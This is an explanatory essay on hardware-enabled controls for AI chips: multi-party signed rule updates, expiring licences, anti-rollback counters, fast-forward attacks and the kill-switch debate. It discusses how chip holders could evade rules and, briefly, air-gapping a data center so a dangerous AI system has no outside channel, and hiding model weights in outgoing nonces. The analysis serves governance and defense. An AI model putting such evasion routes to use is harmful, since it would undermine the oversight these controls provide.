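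The operator might be harder to tempt if it never learned which chip was requesting rules. Petrie and colleagues propose something similar for location checks, in which a chip contacts a trusted server without identifying itself. A chip could likewise send only its type and request the rules for that type. The server could still refuse anonymous requests, and the operator couldn't use this arrangement to stop one missing chip.

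Unlike cars, AI chips need individual instructions only if states choose to give them different rules. A single published ruleset is safer when all chips follow the same rules. If the rules differ, a Director that assigns them to classes of chips gives its operator less power than one that assigns them by serial number. Requiring agreement between two Directors, each run by a different approver, would limit each operator's power further, but either approver could then block a change of rules.

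### Changing who may sign

The list of approvers will change during the chips' lifetime. States may join or leave the agreement, or break up. Dalrymple wants a mechanism that lets a quorum change the quorum, so that one government or a small group could start the system and others could join later without new hardware.

TUF's root updates already provide most of this. Suppose a chip leaves the factory with a root file that only its manufacturer can change. Version 2 of the file lists five approvers, P, Q, R, S and T, and requires signatures from all of them. The manufacturer signs version 2 under the old rule, and all five approvers sign it under the new one. Once a chip has installed it, the manufacturer can't change the list back. Adding a sixth approver requires signatures from the original five and the newcomer. Removing an approver requires that approver's signature too.

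A chip that still has version 1 will accept any version 2 from the manufacturer, including one that lists only the manufacturer's own keys. Before relying on the shared list, the approvers would have to confirm that each chip had switched to it, or install it at the factory.

The Secure Boot signing key is harder to deal with. If the manufacturer can still sign the guarantee processor's startup firmware, it can replace the code that reads the root file. The five approvers' signatures then protect the rules from everyone except the manufacturer and anyone who steals its key or orders it to sign.

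Aarne and Petrie offer a possible solution for states in two rival blocs. Each bloc would design and manufacture its own guarantee processor, and every chip would contain both. If the processors' outputs didn't match, the device would lock, so neither bloc could pass a false rule with its own boot key alone. But a fault in either processor, or sabotage by its maker, could stop the chip. Both blocs would also need to trust a physical enclosure to protect the comparison of outputs.

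### Permanent limits on future rules

Requiring unanimous approval protects states from each other, but it doesn't protect chip holders from all of the states acting together. For example, five governments could agree to make chips report every user's work. Dalrymple therefore wants updates to be able to rule out certain policies irreversibly, so that chip holders could trust that the approvers would never impose them, even if they all agreed.

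TUF puts no such limit on its root role. To enforce a permanent limit, an unchangeable layer of firmware beneath the update system would have to recognise forbidden rules. Petrie and colleagues consider this most likely infeasible for early flexHEGs. Engineers would need a formal language for writing rules and exact definitions of terms such as "backdoor" and "phoning home", and they would have to get the permanent firmware right the first time. The people who set the rules might also choose not to restrict themselves.

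A limit on one number would be easier to check. For example, the permanent layer could reject any rule that set a training cap below a certain number of operations. But the rest of the firmware would still have to apply the cap as written.

A related idea is a permanent baseline ruleset that a chip would fall back to if its current rules expired. The baseline would always allow some work, such as computing in small clusters or running particular models that authorities had approved as safe, which would make deadlock less damaging. Petrie and colleagues compare it to a bill of rights. In the 2024 report, chips could return to such a baseline at any time to escape intrusive rules.

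The baseline is hard to choose. Chip holders can use it to avoid the agreed rules if it allows too much, but it hardly protects them if it allows very little. Any flaw in it is also permanent unless users choose to install a repair. For example, nobody could withdraw approval from a model that later turned out to be dangerous.

Aarne and Petrie also consider a ratchet, under which rules could only become more permissive. The simplest version lets chip holders decide whether to install each update, so they can refuse any that adds restrictions. A ratchet might suit a world that began with very strict rules after a major AI accident. But it couldn't tighten the rules in response to new risks. A limit on training operations might look safe at first but become too generous as better algorithms achieved more with the same computing power.

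Permanent limits are therefore most useful when they cover something simple that the designers understand well. The Boot Guard leak showed the problem with making something permanent that later needs to change.

### Signatures for long-lived chips

A large enough quantum computer could work out private keys from public keys for the signature types now in common use, including Ed25519. A threshold wouldn't help, because the root file contains every approver's public key, so an attacker could work out the private keys and sign for all of them.

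*Technical Options* recommends quantum-resistant signatures for this reason, and notes that progress in AI might speed up quantum computing. Dalrymple advises building the best available hardware for such signatures into chips from the start, because the chips may need it before they wear out.

Waiting to adopt quantum-resistant signatures would be risky, even though root updates can replace old keys. A chip can switch safely only if it can check the new type of signature and receives the new root file before anyone can forge the old type. A chip that was in storage during the switch would still accept an attacker's root file. The boot key also has to be quantum-resistant, especially if its hash is in fuses, as with Boot Guard.

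Quantum-resistant signatures are larger. The smallest under ML-DSA, a standard that NIST published in 2024, takes 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for Ed25519. A rule change in the five-approver example carries ten signatures, which would take up about 24 kilobytes. That is little for a file that rarely changes. Approvers who worry that the newer mathematics may have an undiscovered weakness could require both types of signature on every update.

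### Abuse of power and deadlock

Critics may object that any system able to restrict the world's AI chips is too dangerous to build, whoever signs the rules. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that those who set the rules could exert great power over the chips' users at very little cost.

The flexHEG papers offer several replies. Only powerful data-center chips would have the controls, not people's phones and laptops. National laws or constitutions could forbid uses unrelated to international security. Several rival states would have to consent to each rule. The papers also argue that if governments come to see AI as comparable to nuclear technology, they will try to control it anyway, perhaps through inspections, extensive reporting and strict limits on who may buy chips. The 2024 report points out that a government could already require cloud companies to monitor their customers.

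Requiring rival states to consent to the rules would help stop one government from using them for its own political project, but it would offer little protection against restrictions that all the governments like. Seriously alarmed governments would plausibly impose controls anyway, but that doesn't mean they would use cheap, automatic controls as sparingly as expensive ones.

Aarne and Petrie rely mainly on the power to extend existing rules to handle deadlock and, later, on a baseline ruleset. They also consider accepting the deadlock, suggesting that each major party might reasonably have the right to stop AI development if it could threaten everyone. They think this veto would work best if it covered only chips used for research and development, while chips running important services could continue under a baseline.

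They also use a simple model to ask whether two rival states would stay in an agreement at all. Keeping it is worth 1 to each state. Winning an unrestricted AI race is worth v, and losing or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. If the race has a probability c of ending in catastrophe, and the first state to leave otherwise wins with probability p, leaving pays only when

v × (1 − c) × p > 1

With v = 1.5 and c = 0.1, p must exceed about 0.74. If winning is worth twice as much as keeping the agreement, a p of 0.56 is enough. The result depends heavily on numbers nobody can measure. The model also treats defeat by a rival as no better than a catastrophe, which the paper itself calls unrealistic.

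The model helps explain why they think an agreement based on verification might be more stable than one based on enforced rules. If a state evades enforced rules, its rivals' chips are still bound by them, so the state gets a larger head start and p rises. If chips only report which rules they follow, rivals can respond at once, although a sudden race could then be more dangerous.

Petrie and colleagues reach a similar view out of concern for chip holders. They think early flexHEGs would best protect privacy by verifying claims, and perhaps enforcing voluntary commitments, without forced updates. A chip holder could then refuse a harmful rule even if every approver had signed it, but could also refuse a necessary one.

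## Keeping rules current when the chip holder prefers old ones

TUF is designed for people who want the newest software. If an attacker hides version 4.3 of a PDF reader from its users, their clients eventually report a problem, and the users can look for the update elsewhere. A chip holder, however, may prefer the old version. Suppose version 7 of the rules allows training runs of up to 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and version 8 lowers the limit to 10²⁵. A company halfway through a run of 5 × 10²⁵ operations would like to stay on version 7. It controls the building, the network and every message that reaches its chips, and it can freeze them on the old rules by not installing the new ones.

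TUF's expiry dates don't prevent a chip holder from keeping old rules. When metadata expires, a TUF client stops accepting updates, but the programs already on the computer keep working, which is all this holder wants. An AI chip therefore has to stop or slow its computing when the metadata expires.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) notes that work on chip security has mostly tried to protect users, whereas here the users may be the attackers. Sending their chips a command to stop wouldn't work because, as Petrie and colleagues point out, the owner decides what information reaches the device and could block the command. The proposed solutions therefore let the chip run only while it keeps receiving permission, like a dead man's switch that cuts the power when the driver lets go.

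### Rules with a limited lifetime

In the scheme Aarne and Petrie describe, every rule update has its own lifetime, such as three months, which a clock in the device measures. If the holder doesn't install a newer update before that time runs out, the device locks. The first versions might last only a month, so that the approvers could fix bugs quickly. Later lifetimes could be longer, or shorter again if AI developed so fast that the rules needed frequent changes.

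The chip must also refuse to go back to older rules. Otherwise a state could install version 8, send its rivals signed evidence that it had done so, and then return to version 7. A state can still gain by delaying the update. If version 7 expires three months after version 8 comes out, and everyone else installs version 8 at once, then for three months only the delaying state's chips may do the larger training runs that version 8 forbids.

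Expiry also creates a deadline for the approvers. Suppose version 7 expires on 31 March, and the five approvers from the earlier example, P, Q, R, S and T, can't agree on version 8. Aarne and Petrie would let a majority extend the old rules. P, Q and R sign a statement that version 7 remains valid until 30 June, and each chip that receives it updates the expiry date. The rules don't change, so an extension can safely require fewer signatures than a new rule.

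Requiring a majority gives less protection when there are fewer approvers. If there are only three, two of them can refuse to extend the rules until the third gives in to their demands. But too low a threshold lets an approver secretly extend old rules for its own chips. Other states could request signed reports from those chips showing which rules they are running, but Aarne and Petrie note that the holder might claim some chips had been lost in transit when they were really in a secret data center.

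### Licences that require the latest rules

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes a second mechanism, an operating licence that states the oldest version of the rules a chip may use. Here is a simplified licence for one chip:

```
operating licence
  chip              7f21...
  licence number    58
  minimum rules     version 8
  allowance         1 day of use
  signatures        P, Q
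```

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, worked out a licensing procedure that a firmware update could add to existing chips. With the minimum version included, it would go as follows:

1. When the chip starts, it checks that the manufacturer signed its firmware. It then looks in its memory for an unused licence.
2. It checks that the licence has valid signatures and is for this chip. The licence number must be higher than any the chip has used before, so the holder can't use the same licence twice.
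3. It compares the minimum version with its installed rules. A chip on version 7 refuses to compute until its holder installs version 8.
4. It permanently records the licence number and adds the allowance to a meter.
5. The meter counts down as the chip works. At zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence.

When the approvers agree on version 8, their servers start issuing licences that require it. The holder can still refuse the update, but its chips stop when their last licences run out. A secret extension of version 7 would no longer be enough to keep a chip running, because the chip would also need a new licence that accepted version 7.

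The licence does much the same job as TUF's timestamp file. Both are short statements of what is current, which a server can sign automatically and which soon expire. However, a missed timestamp only blocks updates, while a missed licence stops the chip. Whoever signs licences for individual chips can also stop any one of them by withholding its licence, whereas a timestamp's signer can't easily single out one client because the file is the same for everyone.

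A stolen licence key is more valuable than a stolen timestamp key. A thief with enough licence keys could sell licences to anyone who wanted to keep version 7, and the chips would run until the rules themselves expired. In his 2025 design for an off-switch, Petrie suggests requiring several parties to sign and using different keys for different batches of chips.

### Ten minutes, one day or ninety days

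The length of a licence determines how long a holder can put off a new rule and how long the chips can keep working if the licence servers fail. Suppose each chip renews its licence halfway through its term.

| Licence lifetime | Longest an old rule survives | New signature for each chip | Signatures per chip per year | Outage before a chip stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 10 minutes | Every 5 minutes | About 105,000 | 5 to 10 minutes |
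| 1 day | 1 day | Every 12 hours | 730 | 12 to 24 hours |
| 90 days | 90 days | Every 45 days | About 8 | 45 to 90 days |

An old rule can stay in force for as long as the chip can keep working through an outage, because a chip that receives no licence can't distinguish a failed server from a cable its holder has unplugged. Any time allowed for repairs is therefore also available to a holder who wants to delay a new rule.

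Ten-minute licences would suit the emergency response Dalrymple has in mind, but a 15-minute server failure would stop every chip that depended on it. Only automatic servers could sign so often. With 90-day licences, people could sign batches with offline keys and few outages would matter, but the company in the example could probably finish its training run. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, which would leave time to restore the connection, switch to a satellite link or carry the files in by hand.

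The approvers also have to give honest holders time to install the new rules. If they publish version 8 a week before the licences require it, and each licence lasts a day, a chip can keep using version 7 for up to eight days after version 8 is published.

The servers can broadcast new rules more often than licences expire. Suppose they broadcast any new rules every ten minutes, but each licence lasts a day. A cooperative holder's chips switch within ten minutes, and an outage of several hours doesn't stop any chips. A hostile holder can block the broadcasts, but can keep its chips on the old rules for at most a day. This works well in an emergency when most holders want to help, but less well when a hostile holder causes the emergency.

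A power cut can undo the benefit of a long licence. In both of Petrie's designs, a chip loses its remaining allowance when it is switched off. Under the 2024 design, it can restart with an unused licence stored in its memory. The 2025 design requires a freshly made licence after every restart, so a data center that lost power and its outside connection at the same time might be unable to restart its chips, even if their licences had 89 days left.

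### Data centers with no internet connection

Some data centers keep their chips off the internet for security. Licences and rule updates are small files, so they can arrive by other routes. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) mentions physical media as one such route. In Petrie's 2024 design, the holder could email the chips' identity numbers to the regulator and carry the licences into the data center. Repeating this process would be easy every 90 days and tedious every day, but it would be impossible every ten minutes.

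Frequent renewals could come through a data diode, a link that physically allows data in but not out. Dalrymple wants chips to be able to receive new rules this way, because a data center running a very dangerous AI system should give the system no channel to the outside world. An antenna could pick up signed broadcasts from a satellite and pass them through the diode.

A TUF timestamp would work well over such a link, since the same file goes to everyone and needs no reply. Numbered licences would also work well if the regulator already had the list of chips. But Petrie's 2025 design needs two-way traffic, because each of the thousands of security blocks in a chip generates a 128-bit random number, called a nonce, and accepts only a licence made for that number. The holder can't reuse an old licence because the number will have changed. Even after 36 trillion licences, the chance that a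 new number matches an earlier one is about 1 in 10²⁵.

The nonces have to leave the data center at every renewal. If it had 100,000 chips, each containing 10,000 security blocks, it would send out 16 gigabytes of random numbers each time. Encrypted data also looks random, so a guard who inspected the outgoing disk couldn't easily tell whether someone had hidden part of a secret AI model on it. Using only one nonce per chip would reduce the total to 1.6 megabytes, but would lose the protection of thousands of independent checks.

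### Clocks and usage meters

A chip that receives a one-way broadcast needs to know the date, or its holder could record today's message and replay it for months. The holder also controls any time signal that arrives over the network, and could block it to keep old files valid, as in the clock attack on Uptane. An AI chip therefore needs its own clock that keeps running while the chip is off and that the holder can't set.

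The alternative is to measure use. Petrie's 2024 design counts clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a processor's work. His example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which a chip running at 2 billion cycles a second would use up in just under six days. All AI chips can count cycles, and the counter doesn't have to run while the chip is off.

But a usage meter limits how much computing a chip can do, not the date by which it must do it. A holder could leave some chips idle for a year while collecting their licences, then run them under year-old rules. To prevent this, Petrie suggests that the regulator issue more licences only after a chip provides signed evidence that it has used its previous ones. *Technical Options* similarly suggests usage reports. Nonces prevent some of this hoarding without a clock, because nobody can make a licence until the chip has generated the nonce for it. The holder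 could still save an accepted allowance for later if the meter stopped while the chip was idle.

### Counters that can't go back

To reject older rules, the chip must keep a record of the newest version it has accepted, and its holder must not be able to change that record. A common solution is to keep the count in a row of fuses. The chip burns one more fuse for each new version, and because burning a fuse is permanent, the count can never go down.

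CHIPS Alliance's *Security Version Number (SVN) Anti-Rollback Specification* describes such a counter for Caliptra, an open-source security component for data-center chips. For some components, the minimum version set by the fuses can be lower than the version that is running. A release can have version number 10 and leave the minimum at 7, so that the operator can return to versions 7 to 9 if the new release is faulty. This is sensible for ordinary firmware, but for AI rules it would let the holder return to version 7 until someone raised the minimum. A licence that requires version 10 would prevent this without the need to burn any fuses.

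Fuses also run out. The specification gives Caliptra's main firmware 16 bytes of them, enough for 128 steps. They would last more than ten years at one step a month, but only 21 hours at one step every ten minutes. Recording used licences this way also takes many fuses. Daily licences for five years would take about 1,800, and Petrie guessed in 2024 that existing chips might have only tens or hundreds to spare.

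Numbers that change often need protected memory that the chip can rewrite. Ordinary flash memory isn't enough on its own, because the holder could copy its contents before using a licence and put the copy back afterwards. Having the chip sign the numbers doesn't help, since the old copy has a valid signature too. The chip can instead store the numbers in flash memory and keep their hash in a small area that only the chip can write to. If the holder restores an old copy, the hashes won't match. The approvers' public keys need the same protection, or the holder could substitute different keys.

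All of these checks also depend on physical defenses that stop the holder from tampering with the chip to bypass them.

### When a fast-forward attack is permanent

TUF recovers from a fast-forward attack by having clients delete the false version number. A chip can't delete a burned fuse.

Suppose a chip counts rule versions by burning fuses, and has burned 12 of its 128. A thief who has stolen enough signing keys signs an update numbered 128, and the chip burns the remaining fuses. The approvers replace the stolen keys, but the chip now rejects version 13 and everything else below 128. If it accepts only numbers higher than its counter, nobody can update it again, and it will soon lock for good when its rules expire.

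Caliptra is less strict, because it accepts any version at or above the minimum. The approvers could number all their later updates 128, and the chip would install them. But the chip could no longer use its fuses to tell an old update from a new one. A chip holder could then choose the most permissive rules of those numbered 128, unless licences or other memory prevented it. The attack would therefore appeal to holders who want to escape future rules as well as to saboteurs who want to disable the chips.

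An honest mistake could do the same damage. The CHIPS Alliance specification warns that nobody can undo a release that raises the minimum too far. To limit the risk, it lets only the permanent code that runs before any updatable firmware burn fuses, and only when a signed image calls for it. A separate fuse field caps the number the chip will accept for its main list of firmware. A low maximum would leave some fuses unburned after an attack, although the specification doesn't explain how an operator would raise that maximum later.

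The chip could also allow only one step per update, as TUF does with root files. The thief could still sign 116 updates in a row, so the chip would have to wait a few weeks between steps as well. Genuine emergency updates could still go out during the wait if they didn't need to burn a fuse.

Licences need a limit too. Someone who stole the licence keys could sign licence number 2,000,000,000 and make a chip reject every later genuine licence. If the chip keeps the licence number in rewritable memory, replacing the licence keys can reset it, as in TUF. The minimum rule version in a licence should likewise apply only for the life of that licence. Otherwise servers with online keys could change the chip permanently.

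### What existing chips provide

CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* specification is the most relevant of the open designs because it covers data-center GPUs and other accelerators. It provides signed firmware, a unique identity for each chip and signed reports of what the chip is running. It leaves updates and recovery outside the core, partly because anyone with physical access can "trivially nullify" them. That is acceptable when a holder who blocks an update harms only themselves, but rule updates need expiry so that refusing one puts the holder at a disadvantage.

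Caliptra also assumes that the device owner should have some control over firmware updates. In one arrangement it describes, the manufacturer and the owner both sign the firmware, so the owner can block unwanted updates. If AI rules were distributed this way, a chip holder could also stay on the old version by refusing to sign the new one. The anti-rollback specification includes a fuse that disables version checks when burned. The fuse is for development and manufacturing, and the specification forbids burning it on finished products. If a chip's holder wants to return to older rules, the hardware would have to make burning the fuse impossible.

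OpenTitan, another open-source security chip design, is further from this use. *Technical Options* mentions it only as a possible foundation for a guarantee processor, and estimates that designing a suitable one would take 10 to 40 person-years. The processor's requirements include rollback protection, a reliable clock and secure memory.

Nvidia's H100, which is already on sale, has signed firmware, rollback protection and a way to revoke keys, according to the company's product brief as quoted by Petrie in 2024. He concluded that the chip probably had what the firmware-only licensing scheme needed, but he couldn't tell how much protected memory was free. He estimated that a working prototype would take three months and a more robust version six. But *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) reports that leading AI chips lack a dedicated hardware security module and that Nvidia's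 rely instead on a processor with broader duties.

Expiring permission has some commercial precedent. Intel already sells licences that unlock extra functions in some of its processors, under the name Intel On Demand. But those customers are paying for a feature, so Intel On Demand doesn't show that a chip could withstand a government trying to avoid a rule.

### Is expiry a kill switch?

In August 2025, shortly after China's regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in its AI chips, the company's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, as MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) reports. The statement calls such built-in controls "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". It argues that a kill switch creates a single point of failure and a permanent flaw that users can't control,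 and compares the idea to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake.

The statement also mentions the Clipper Chip, which the US government introduced in 1993. The chip encrypted communications but had a backdoor that let the government read them. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and Nvidia says the backdoor's existence undermined users' confidence.

Some of these objections apply only to secret controls. Nvidia objects to switches that work without the user's knowledge and consent, whereas Dalrymple wants every rule that can stop a chip to be public. He also wants owners to be able to trust that the mechanism will never reveal or alter their data, which is the opposite of what Clipper offered. Requiring signatures from several approvers prevents a hacker from taking control with one stolen key. Nvidia also has a commercial reason to object, since foreign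 customers may avoid chips that another government can stop.

But an expiring licence is indeed a kill switch, because its issuers can stop a chip by doing nothing. Petrie and colleagues themselves call a general licence requirement "effectively a remote off-switch". Publishing the rules doesn't protect a hospital whose chips stop during an outage, and requiring several signatures doesn't help if the signers are the ones abusing their power.

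Petrie warns that if an attacker destroyed every copy of the keys that sign licences, the chips would be permanently disabled, so he recommends keeping backups in several places. His 2025 design makes this risk worse by building the matching public keys into the circuits, where nobody can replace them. A root file like TUF's would let the approvers authorise new licence keys, but it would also give a chip holder another piece of updatable memory to attack.

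### Baselines, slowdowns and verification

The baseline ruleset introduced earlier could soften expiry by letting a chip with no valid licence still run in a small group of chips. Petrie and colleagues would have the chip confirm the group's size and check that the group's outside connection was too slow for it to join a larger one. They argue that banning computing on this scale would achieve little, because a malicious user could get as much computing power from ordinary chips.

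If the baseline also allowed popular models and common scientific simulations, most chips that only run finished AI models might never need a licence. An outage would then interrupt the development of new models but leave existing services running, which would address much of Nvidia's objection.

A chip could instead slow down when its licence expires. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* suggests restricting one function, such as transfers to memory, or slowing the whole chip. This is less disruptive in an outage, but 100,000 chips at a tenth of their normal speed would still do roughly as much work as 10,000 unrestricted ones, all under the old rules. A slowdown therefore works better with a limit on how many chips can work together.

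The third reply is the verification-only approach described earlier, which forces no updates. If the company in the example stayed on version 7, its chips' signed reports would show it, and other parties could respond with sanctions or by leaving the agreement. An outage would delay the reports, but the chips would keep running. The reports would still need to be recent and the chips would still need to refuse rollbacks. Otherwise, a holder could report version 8 in the morning and train under version 7 in the afternoon.

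Petrie and colleagues also describe a middle option, in which a holder voluntarily commits its chips to certain rules for a fixed time and can't withdraw early. Two rivals could each make 90-day commitments and promise to renew them 30 days before they expire. If one didn't renew, the other would have a month's warning before any of its rival's chips were free of the rules.

Reports and voluntary commitments can work for a holder who would be embarrassed or punished if caught. They offer little protection against one who doesn't care about being caught, or whose chips are at a secret location. The holder of a smuggled chip could send no reports, but the chip would still stop working when its licence expired.
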